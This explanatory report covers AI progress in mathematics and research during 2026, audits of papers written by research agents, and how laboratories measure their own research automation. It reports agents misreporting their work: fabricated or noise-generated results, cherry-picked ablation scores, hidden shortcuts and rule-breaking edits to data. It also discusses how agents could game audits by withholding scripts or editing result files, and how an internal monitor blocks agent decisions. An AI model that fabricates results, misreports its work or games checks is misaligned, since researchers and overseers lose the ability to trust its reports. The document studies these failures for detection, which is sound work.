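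The entries also vary in how much mathematics they represent. In January 2026, Tao described a trade-off in the examples so far. Solutions that AI produced completely alone were usually short and followed standard techniques, and in many cases somebody had already proved a very similar result. In the papers that solved difficult problems, people had done most of the work, and AI had helped with tasks such as code and references. Barreto's solutions fit this pattern. He joined the Gemini study as an author and stressed there that the arguments for Problem 728 and several others closely follow earlier human work.

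### First Proof's first round

Erdős problems are a poor test of whether a model can solve a problem or only find an existing solution, since the solution may already be in an obscure paper. Eleven mathematicians designed First Proof to remove this uncertainty. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They had proved each answer in roughly five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form in early February and released them on 13 February.

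The questions were mostly lemmas, small steps in larger projects. The test didn't cover choosing a good question or inventing a theory, which the organisers consider more important parts of research. They also said that ten questions without a formal grading scheme shouldn't count as a benchmark. A question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each answer rather than just compare it with the official one.

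The First Proof organisers tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, giving each model one attempt and no follow-up. They wrote that the best public systems struggled with many of the questions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and that two of the proofs held up under expert review. This is a secondary account, so the exact number is less certain than the general result.

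Anyone could take part, and the rules on human help were loose. The organisers wanted to know what AI could do without an expert's help, and asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. The Sociable reported that the rules prohibited people from contributing mathematical ideas, but the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules or graded the solutions. People discussed correctness on a public forum, and nobody verified that the AI systems had worked alone.

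On 14 February, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems by a model it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six had a high chance of being correct. After reading the official commentary and other people's analysis, OpenAI decided that one of the six, its attempt at Problem 2, was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, therefore lists five as likely correct and says that several others were still under review. Two weeks later, The Sociable mistakenly presented six as the updated number.

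OpenAI also described how its staff had helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. They also passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts by hand. OpenAI admitted that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

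This was much better reporting than in October. OpenAI published the attempts themselves, said how confident it was in each group, and corrected the count within a week. But its "at least five" can't be compared with the public models' two. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) leaves nearly every quantity unspecified in its general claim about AI's abilities: some tools can do some research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. The two First Proof counts differ in almost all of these quantities. The public count came from finished models with a single attempt, while OpenAI's came from an unreleased model with repeated attempts and experts who could choose among them. When people choose the best attempt by hand, they are partly responsible for the success.

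### Stronger models and stricter counting

AI has improved so much at mathematics since early 2026 that these results no longer show what it can do. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946. The conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed its correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper for *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

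More results followed from August onwards. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no point now that AI can solve them. First Proof's organisers used the experience of counting claims in the earlier episodes to redesign their test.

The organisers ran all the systems themselves in the second round, in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call public models repeatedly) built by academic teams. Each system received ten new problems, had 24 hours, and got no human help once it had started. The teams had to let the organisers publish the code, outputs and logs. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each solution.

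A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor errors from major ones, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a specialist to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. There were 39 solutions, because a technical fault had cost one system an answer. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. This doesn't mean that any system solved seven, as *From Solvers to Research* points out. (Nine of the survey's authors worked on one of the four systems, which they disclose.)

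Referees reported that AI solutions tended to prove routine steps in great detail and skip the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. On one problem, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a related question. Several solutions copied his phrasing and even his labels without citing him, which the organisers said would count as plagiarism if a human had done it. The pass count doesn't reflect this because the organisers had told referees to pass any correct and comprehensible solution, however bad its citations.

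The third round, released on 14 October 2026, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. It tested five systems on ten problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, a harness that had also taken part in June, passed nine at a total cost of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra passed seven with a single call per problem, at a total cost of $36. The other three systems passed four, three and none. In February, public models given one attempt had reportedly solved two problems from a set with shorter proofs. The problems and grading changed between rounds, so these figures don't give a rate of progress, but the improvement is large.

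In the third round, a wrong proof could also score below zero for correctness, because an expert has to spend time reading it to find out that it is wrong. A blank or openly partial answer scored zero. Counting only correct proofs would have given the public models of February two points for ten confident submissions, with no penalty for the other eight.

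## Auditing papers written by research agents, 2026

First Proof's referees could look for errors in the proofs, but a referee of an experimental paper sees only a description of the work, and an agent can describe an experiment it never ran. During 2026, several teams built tools that compare machine-written papers with the code, logs and references behind them.

What such a tool can check depends on what developers release. In the August survey by Ding and colleagues, developers released code for 83% of systems but seeds or execution traces for only 38%. For 38% of systems, they reported some method of checking whether findings were new. When a second person classified the systems, the two raters agreed less often about novelty checks, autonomy and the selection of results than about which files developers had released. Ding and colleagues therefore advise treating the rates that depend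 on interpretation as a rough indication, though their counts of released files are more reliable.

An auditor who has the code but no logs can find out what the program does now, but not what it did when the agent wrote the paper or how many runs the agent left out.

### Checking each number against the code

FabScore, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe in *FABSCORE*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses a coding agent to check a paper claim by claim:

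1. The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, along with the labels of the figures.
2. It reads the paper, the code and any saved logs, looking for contradictions. This settles some claims without running anything.
3. It runs the relevant experiments for the claims that remain.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

FabScore marks a claim "verified" if the code or a run supports it. It marks the claim a "data fabrication" if the program used different data from that in the paper, an "experiment fabrication" if the procedure differs, and a "result fabrication" if the number differs from what the code or logs show. The other two verdicts, "no code files" and "insufficient evidence", count as unverifiable. When a claim has several faults, FabScore records the one that comes earliest in the experiment, so wrong data takes priority over a wrong procedure.

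One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which it defined as the share of trials that reached the goal, but the script generated this number by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. However, "fabrication" is a broad term here. About a quarter of the experiment fabrications were formulas or metrics that the agent had programmed incorrectly, which most people would call mistakes in a human's paper.

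Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 papers. These came from Sakana's AI Scientist, from an agent by the team behind MLR-Bench, from a 2026 system called FARS, and from Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for AI first authors. Of the 6,978 claims in these papers, FabScore verified 50.0%, classed 21.2% as fabricated and could not check the other 28.8%.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
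| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Of the claims FabScore could check, 37% in the accepted conference papers and 64% in the rejected ones were fabricated. It couldn't check two thirds of the accepted papers' claims, so this difference may be misleading. FARS did far better than anything else in the table. Chen and colleagues suggest that its newer models and more elaborate arrangement of agents may explain this, but the systems also worked on different tasks, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

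Six people with experience in AI research checked FabScore's findings on 30 papers to see how often it wrongly flags fabrication. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the coding agent, FabScore flagged 144 fabrications and the evaluators confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. With OpenAI's Codex, it flagged 337 and they confirmed 270, or 80.1%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because precision matters most in accusations of fabrication.

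That choice reduced the number of fabrications found, which the precision figure does not measure. On the same 30 papers, Codex found 128 more confirmed fabrications than Claude Code did. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, Claude Code missed close to half of what Codex correctly found. The evaluators checked only claims that FabScore had flagged, so the number of fabrications that both agents missed is unknown. The overall rate of 21.2% is therefore probably too low.

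AI reviewers at Agents4Science missed most of these problems. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of the conference papers, and the AI reviews raised concerns about only 13.8% of them (another model judged whether a review had covered a claim). Detection rates ranged from 10.2% for experiment fabrications to 51.9% for data fabrications. Reviews that picked up a fabrication usually did so because the paper contradicted itself, and only 4.1% of those reviews had noticed a mismatch between the paper and the code. Waks and Glocker's model reviewers similarly noticed contradictions inside a package but not missing files.

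### Chains of evidence

FabScore examines a paper after an agent has finished it. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make the agent keep track of its evidence while it works. Its standard, the chain of evidence, requires every claim to be traceable through recorded steps to a source. A cited paper must exist and contain what the agent attributes to it. A number must be traceable to a recorded output, and a description of a method to the code that carries it out. A conclusion must follow from claims that meet the same standard.

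ScientistOne, a research agent built at Google Cloud AI Research, cites only papers it has retrieved from a scholarly database. It first drafts an outline in which each factual claim carries a tag identifying its source, such as the line of a log where a number appears. A program checks that each tag points to a source that exists, and a model looks for overclaims and unfair comparisons. Once the full paper is written, a verifier checks the paper's claims against their sources again.

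Meng and colleagues also designed an audit that works on any system's papers. It reruns the submitted program to check whether it reproduces the headline score, and it looks up every reference. Models then judge whether the program breaks the rules of the task and whether the paper's method section matches the code. Five systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, each produced 15 papers on problems such as sending data cheaply between cloud providers.

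| System | Headline score reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | Nonexistent references | Method matches code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

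(Three papers per system have no entry in the first column because their scores depend on the speed of the hardware.)

DeepScientist shows why one check isn't enough. The scores in its papers could nearly always be reproduced, but a fifth of the references didn't exist, and two thirds of the papers described a different method from the one in the code.

AI Scientist v2 often reported a score from the wrong experiment. In one paper, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, a score from an ablation (a run in which the agent had removed or changed one component). Meng and colleagues traced four of the system's seven failures to this pattern, which they call cherry-picking. In one of the four, though, the paper reported a worse score than the real one, so some of these errors may be accidental.

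Some of the other low marks come more from the test than from the systems. AI Scientist v2 was made for training machine-learning models, and Meng and colleagues advise readers to leave it out of comparisons on task rules and method descriptions. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors reran the programs. Its three references counted as nonexistent were all to one real paper, listed under a wrong title.

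ScientistOne's own results also call for some caution, because the same team designed the agent and the audit. The agent discards candidate programs that appear to break the task rules before it chooses one, so a clean record on that check is nearly guaranteed by design, much as it was for EviBound's gates. The samples are also small. A system that reproduced its score 80% of the time would still get 12 out of 12 in about 7% of such tests. The verifier also missed one false description, in a paper that claimed "LLM-guided evolutionary search" for a program that never calls a language model.

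The model judges were a weak point of the audit. In one paper, AI-Researcher broke the rules by moving values between the columns of a table, which raised its score and ruined the data. DeepScientist did the same in another paper, but only two of five judges flagged it, so the majority vote cleared the paper.

### Numbers that reproduce from the wrong method

An experiment can rerun successfully even if the paper describes it incorrectly. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, which therefore audits each paper twice. In the static audit, it records the components, data, settings and result involved in each claim, then looks for the corresponding code. In the dynamic audit, it runs the experiments. It may repair a file path or a software setting, but it may not change the method.

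ReAgent also distinguishes a result that it couldn't test from one that came out wrong. One repository reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only part of the procedure. It classed the claim as "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

The papers came from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published methods. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of its 188 repositories because they were impossible to verify, in 79 cases because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They audited the other 96 by hand to establish the right answers. In 28 repositories, the code contradicted the report in at least one way. The most common problem was an implementation that differed substantially from the description (10 repositories), followed by data leakage (seven).

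Only 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, and eight of those 33 had code that didn't match the claims. An auditor who only reran the code would have passed all eight. ReAgent's static audit caught seven of them.

ReAgent is less reliable on the whole set of 96 repositories. Its static verdicts were right for 78.1% of them, but labeling every repository consistent would have been right for 70.8%. The published percentages imply that ReAgent caught 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 consistent ones, so about four in ten of its flags were wrong. A version of Luo and colleagues' 2025 auditor, which they had designed for other faults, flagged 94 of the 96.

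### Real numbers in the wrong place

A paper can describe its method correctly and still report numbers that came from a different experiment. A number's provenance is the link between it and the exact run, metric and file that produced it. *Beyond fabrication* traced provenance by hand in the papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. *Into the Unknown* had also published the agents' working files, so outsiders could look for the source of each number.

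Two members of the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. After they removed settings and other items that weren't results, 211 claims remained. Of these, 158 were traceable, 47 were real values from the wrong source, and six appeared nowhere in the files. After adjusting for how it had drawn the sample, the team estimated that about 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source. Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, the baseline's result as the new method's, or one seed's result as the average over three. One number matched only a timing measurement.

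An invented example shows how a provenance check works. Suppose a paper says that a new weather model has a mean storm error of 0.312, and the agent's files contain these entries:

| Entry | Value |
| --- | --- |
| new model / storm / mean error | 0.3473 |
| baseline / storm / mean error | 0.3121 |
| timing / step / seconds | 0.3118 |

Suppose a paper reports that its new model has a mean storm error of 0.312. A program that only checks whether the number exists finds two entries that round to 0.312 and accepts the claim. A provenance check looks up the entry for the new model's mean storm error and finds 0.3473. The paper has credited the new model with the baseline's result, and the new model is actually worse than the baseline.

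Checking only whether a reported number appeared somewhere in the files caught few unsupported numbers. In the two hand-labelled samples, this check accepted 87% and 95% of them. When the team slightly changed reported numbers so that they were certain to be wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

The team then wrote a program that tries to identify the right entry from the words around it. Let *C* be the set of words around the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words attached to an entry with a matching value. The score of the match is:

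|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of distinct words across both. The program certifies a claim if its best match scores at least 0.12 and exceeds the scores of ten slightly different numbers, which guards against coincidence.

In the weather example, *C* contains "new", "model", "storm", "mean" and "error". The timing entry shares none of these words and scores zero. The baseline entry shares three, and the two sets together contain six different words, so it scores 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55. None of the ten nearby numbers matches any entry. The program would therefore certify the false claim, because the baseline entry closely resembles the right one.

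The program handles unrelated matches better. In one real paper, an encoder's result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of only 0.11, so the program withheld its certificate. Overall, it certified 85 of the 211 claims. Of those, 78 (92%) were traceable and the other seven were among the 53 unsupported claims. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the traceable claims but accepted 19 of the unsupported ones.

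The program certifies only about a quarter of claims, and most of the claims it doesn't certify are traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. The team recommends sending uncertified claims to a person.

The program checked 99 papers and certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. Astra's average rests on only four papers. The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. Because the judge examines few numbers per paper, the team hypothesizes that Opus 5.5 may get its headline results right but be careless with the rest.

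The choice of judge also matters, especially because Astra graded some of its own papers. When the team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six. Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third. This agreement gives the ranking some support, but the figure of 21 out of 135 could have been quite different with another judge.

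These results look milder than FabScore's. Hard-coded or simulated values accounted for 44.6% of FabScore's experiment fabrications, while the *Into the Unknown* judge almost never found hard-coded values. Most of FabScore's papers came from 2024 and 2025 systems, so agents may have improved since then, but the tasks were also different. Part of the difference is in terminology. FabScore could well class a real value from the wrong run as a result fabrication, because it contradicts the log for the right run.

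### Experiments that don't test the claim

Every number in a paper can come from the experiment the paper says it came from, even if that experiment couldn't answer the question. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in agents trying to reproduce published machine-learning results. When a program runs out of memory, for instance, an agent may shrink its images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64 without saying so. The program then finishes normally but tests the method on a different problem. An agent may also replace a failing part with a lookup table that already contains the answers.

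Shortcuts can also make a good method look bad. Some methods outperform the alternatives only with plenty of data or training. An agent that tests such a method on a small scale may find no advantage and conclude that the original claim was false.

Yu and colleagues' tool, ABE-Ralph, records the required components, data and metrics in a contract before the agent writes any code. After a memory error, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them. When the run ends, the tool compares the structure of the code with the reference method and checks whether the logs make sense. It also tests the numbers. If *m* and *b* are the new results for the method and its baseline, and *m*\* and *b*\* are the published ones, both of these conditions must hold:

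sign(*m* − *b*) = sign(*m*\* − *b*\*) and |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ *ε*

To pass the check, a rerun must show the method beating its baseline if it did so in the original paper, and the method's score must fall within a set tolerance *ε* of the published one. This catches many botched reproductions, but it relies on the original paper being right. Suppose the paper reported 90% accuracy against a baseline of 85%, and a faithful rerun gives 84% against 85%. The rerun fails the check, even though it may have exposed a false claim.

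Yu and colleagues report that 93% of their 30 reproduction runs executed robustly, but by their own argument, that figure doesn't show how many of the runs tested the claim.

Reasoning can also fail when the experiment is sound. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), an ICML position paper, describes agents that tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In four of 20 attempts with the main model, and four of eight with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right through reasoning that broke down when conditions changed. In a separate test, five agents were given partly misleading background information. All five rejected the false part based on the evidence, but one then defended its own choice of measurement with physics that its data contradicted.

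Tracing the numbers wouldn't reveal this, because they are real. The paper proposes testing agents in a setting where a standard measurement is known to fail, and scoring whether they notice without a hint. The rates come from 28 attempts at one problem, so they mean little, but the test would be easy to add to other simulations.

### Who can audit

People can check all of this, but slowly. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) used a randomised experiment to measure how much AI helped. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with minimal supervision. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors, and propose up to two further tests of the findings.

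The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. Assistance brought no measurable benefit, and the assisted teams found significantly fewer major coding errors than the teams without AI. The AI-led teams found fewer errors of every kind and took longer.

The sessions took place between February and November 2024, so the 37% rate is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound and suggest that even this rate could be useful where nobody would otherwise check a paper. However, a failed reproduction would not necessarily mean that the paper was wrong. Teams working without AI could reproduce nearly all the results, so when an AI-led team failed, the team was usually at fault, not the paper. The experiment also used papers by human researchers, whose errors may differ from those of research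 agents.

People checking papers at this pace would not keep up with research agents. If three people each spent seven hours on every one of the 144 papers in the FabScore study, the work would take about 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half for one full-time employee.

AI systems could instead check their own claims. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026), another ICML paper, tests pipelines in which some agents make scientific claims and others criticise and try to refute them. The tests measured the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false. They used five models and covered biomedical claims, statistical experiments and judgments of novelty.

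Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, answering "Uncertain" so often that the pipeline frequently accepted no claims and the false discovery rate was undefined. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything and had a false discovery rate of 75%. Having a model repeatedly refine its own answer made the rate worse for every model tested. Because some models accepted too few claims and GPT-5.4 accepted too many, no single adjustment to the pipeline would fix them all. A project would have to test its own checker on claims already known to be true or false, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

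### Errors that get through

A paper can pass any of these audits and still mislead, because each tool checks for only some of the ways a claim can fail.

| Tool | What it can't detect |
| --- | --- |
| FabScore | Runs that the agent left out of the released files; a poor experiment that the paper describes accurately |
| ScientistOne's audit | Wrong numbers other than the headline score; a real reference that doesn't support the claim; exaggerated wording |
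| ReAgent | Flawed assumptions or an unsuitable design when the code matches the paper |
| The *Beyond fabrication* program | A wrong entry with a similar name; errors in whole numbers, which it ignores, such as "ten seeds" when only nine ran |
| ABE-Ralph | A mistake in the paper that it uses as its reference |

The result chosen as the best of ten seeds could pass several of these checks. If the agent releases the winning seed and reports the result as a single run, the code reproduces the number and the method matches the description.

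Agents could also learn to satisfy an audit without doing better research. Chen and colleagues propose using fabrication rates as a reward signal in training. If a paper makes 40 claims and the code contradicts ten of them, its fabrication rate is 25%. The agent could cut that rate to zero by withholding the scripts behind those ten claims, because FabScore would then have to class them as unverifiable. Rewarding the share of verified claims would prevent this, but the agent could then raise that share from 75% to 87.5% by adding 40 trivial but correct numbers to the original paper.

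None of these teams trained an agent against its own audit, so this risk is an inference. In OpenAI's experiment with a weak grader, the grader's scores rose while the answers got worse, which suggests the risk is realistic. An agent might also learn useful habits, such as stating openly that a result was simulated, so that the paper no longer contradicts the code, or copying numbers into the paper directly from the result files. *Beyond fabrication* recommends copying numbers this way because it would prevent most misattribution.

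But an agent that writes both the paper and the result files could also make them agree by changing the files. In the weather example, it could relabel the baseline's entry as "new model". The paper would then pass both human and automatic provenance checks, unless the auditor reran the code or had a log that the agent couldn't edit.

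## How laboratories measure their own research automation, 2025 and 2026

An auditor can at least ask for the code behind a research agent's paper, but when an AI laboratory reports how much of its own research its models now do, the evidence is in staff messages, private code and internal logs. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that evidence on this kind of automation depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

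Laboratories also use these measurements in their safety policies, so results that impress investors may also determine which safeguards a laboratory has to put in place. If models speed up the research that produces the next models, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. OpenAI's policy therefore includes a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

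### The developer trial

People can be badly wrong about whether AI speeds up their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of this by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Without random assignment, they might have saved AI for easy tasks, which would have made it look faster than it was.

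Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their completion times by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Sixteen people working on code they knew very well can't represent all programmers, and the tools they used are long out of date. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that newer tools sped developers up. But the experiment had become hard to run, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. If AI helped most on those tasks, the follow-up underestimated the benefit.

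The slowdown is therefore poor evidence about programming in late 2026. The developers' mistaken impression is more relevant, because laboratories still ask their staff how much AI helps them.

### Code written by Claude

Laboratories can count code instead of relying on impressions. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic took both numbers from its own records, and outsiders can't inspect the code.

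Together, the two figures suggest that much of Claude's code is additional to what engineers wrote before. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80% of the 800, the engineer still writes the other 160, which is more than in 2024. This comparison is rough, because one figure describes a typical engineer and the other the whole codebase, but it shows how Claude could write 80% of the code without having taken over 80% of what engineers used to do.

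More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, because somebody has to review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company regards this as an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in software development, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads. Releases and downloads reflect finished products more closely than lines of code do, but they are still imperfect measures of useful work, since a team can make a program more reliable without attracting new users.

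### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's newer measure, the R&D Automation Index, covers research as well as code. Anthropic introduced it on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

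Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI. Even a small bias in the ratings could change the result. If 20% of the work were really at AL4 and 70% at AL3, a model that rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 would report 27% at AL4. Ratings that were too low would reduce the figure. Human raters could check for either error by grading a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings.

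The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If Claude could do 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August, many tasks would newly count as ones where AI does "most" of the work, although Claude's contribution to each had grown by only ten percentage points.

These figures don't measure speed. A task that Claude leads may take as long as it did before, or longer if the supervisor has to repair the result. Ghaffary (2026) nevertheless called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

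Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of the bad decisions, so it doesn't show how well the monitor works.

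Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor these metrics. METR has already had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

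### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defined the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI did not specify in this definition how many such tasks the system must complete, how reliably, or with how much help, so outsiders can't tell what result would have counted as missing the goal.

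By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing per day at the company's public prices, and its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running day and night adds three per day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total also includes time agents spend on failed approaches.

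OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

This limits what the claim means but doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI's intern works under human direction. A person who corrects an agent once in an eight-hour task may save most of a day, while one who has to watch it throughout may save no time, and a count of interventions doesn't show which of these happened.

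The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain. The reported success rate would be 67%, but the real one could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks it excluded for this reason.

OpenAI acknowledged that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as these activity metrics, and that agents still devoted only a minimal share of their output to high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but agents may not account for all of the increase, because OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown significantly.

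### Twofold acceleration

Five days after introducing its index, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The model's system card reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which would mean making as much progress in one year as in two years before. Claude was already leading 26% of the company's research and development, but this share does not measure how fast the work advances, so the two findings are compatible.

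Amdahl's law shows how the two are related. Divide the work into types, let *w*ᵢ be the share of the original time that type *i* took, and let *k*ᵢ be how many times faster it now goes. If the steps follow one another, the overall speed-up is:

1 / Σ(*w*ᵢ / *k*ᵢ)

The table below applies this, using invented speed-ups, to a laboratory where AI leads 26% of the work, collaborates on 64% and has little effect on the other 10%.

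| Work that AI leads | Work on which AI collaborates | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes no time at all | No faster | 1.35 times |
| 4 times faster | 1.3 times faster | 1.5 times |
| 4 times faster | 2 times faster | 2.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 3 times faster | 2.9 times |

Even if Claude instantly finished all the work it led, research would go only 35% faster unless the rest of the work sped up too. But in the last two rows, research speed more than doubles with the same 26% share led by Claude. The index therefore can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. This calculation also assumes that the index's shares correspond to working time, which they may not.

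Faster work may not speed up progress by the same amount, either. Experiments need computing capacity, so a team that thinks of ideas twice as fast may wait longer to test them. More computing capacity could also speed up progress without automation, so a measured doubling in the rate of progress would not, alone, show how much automation contributed.

METR has stressed that acceleration can be dangerous long before automation is complete. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it considered a laboratory in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the direction. If those tasks made up 90% of the work and AI made them ten times faster, the calculated overall speed-up would be about 5.3 times.

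### Incentives to report less

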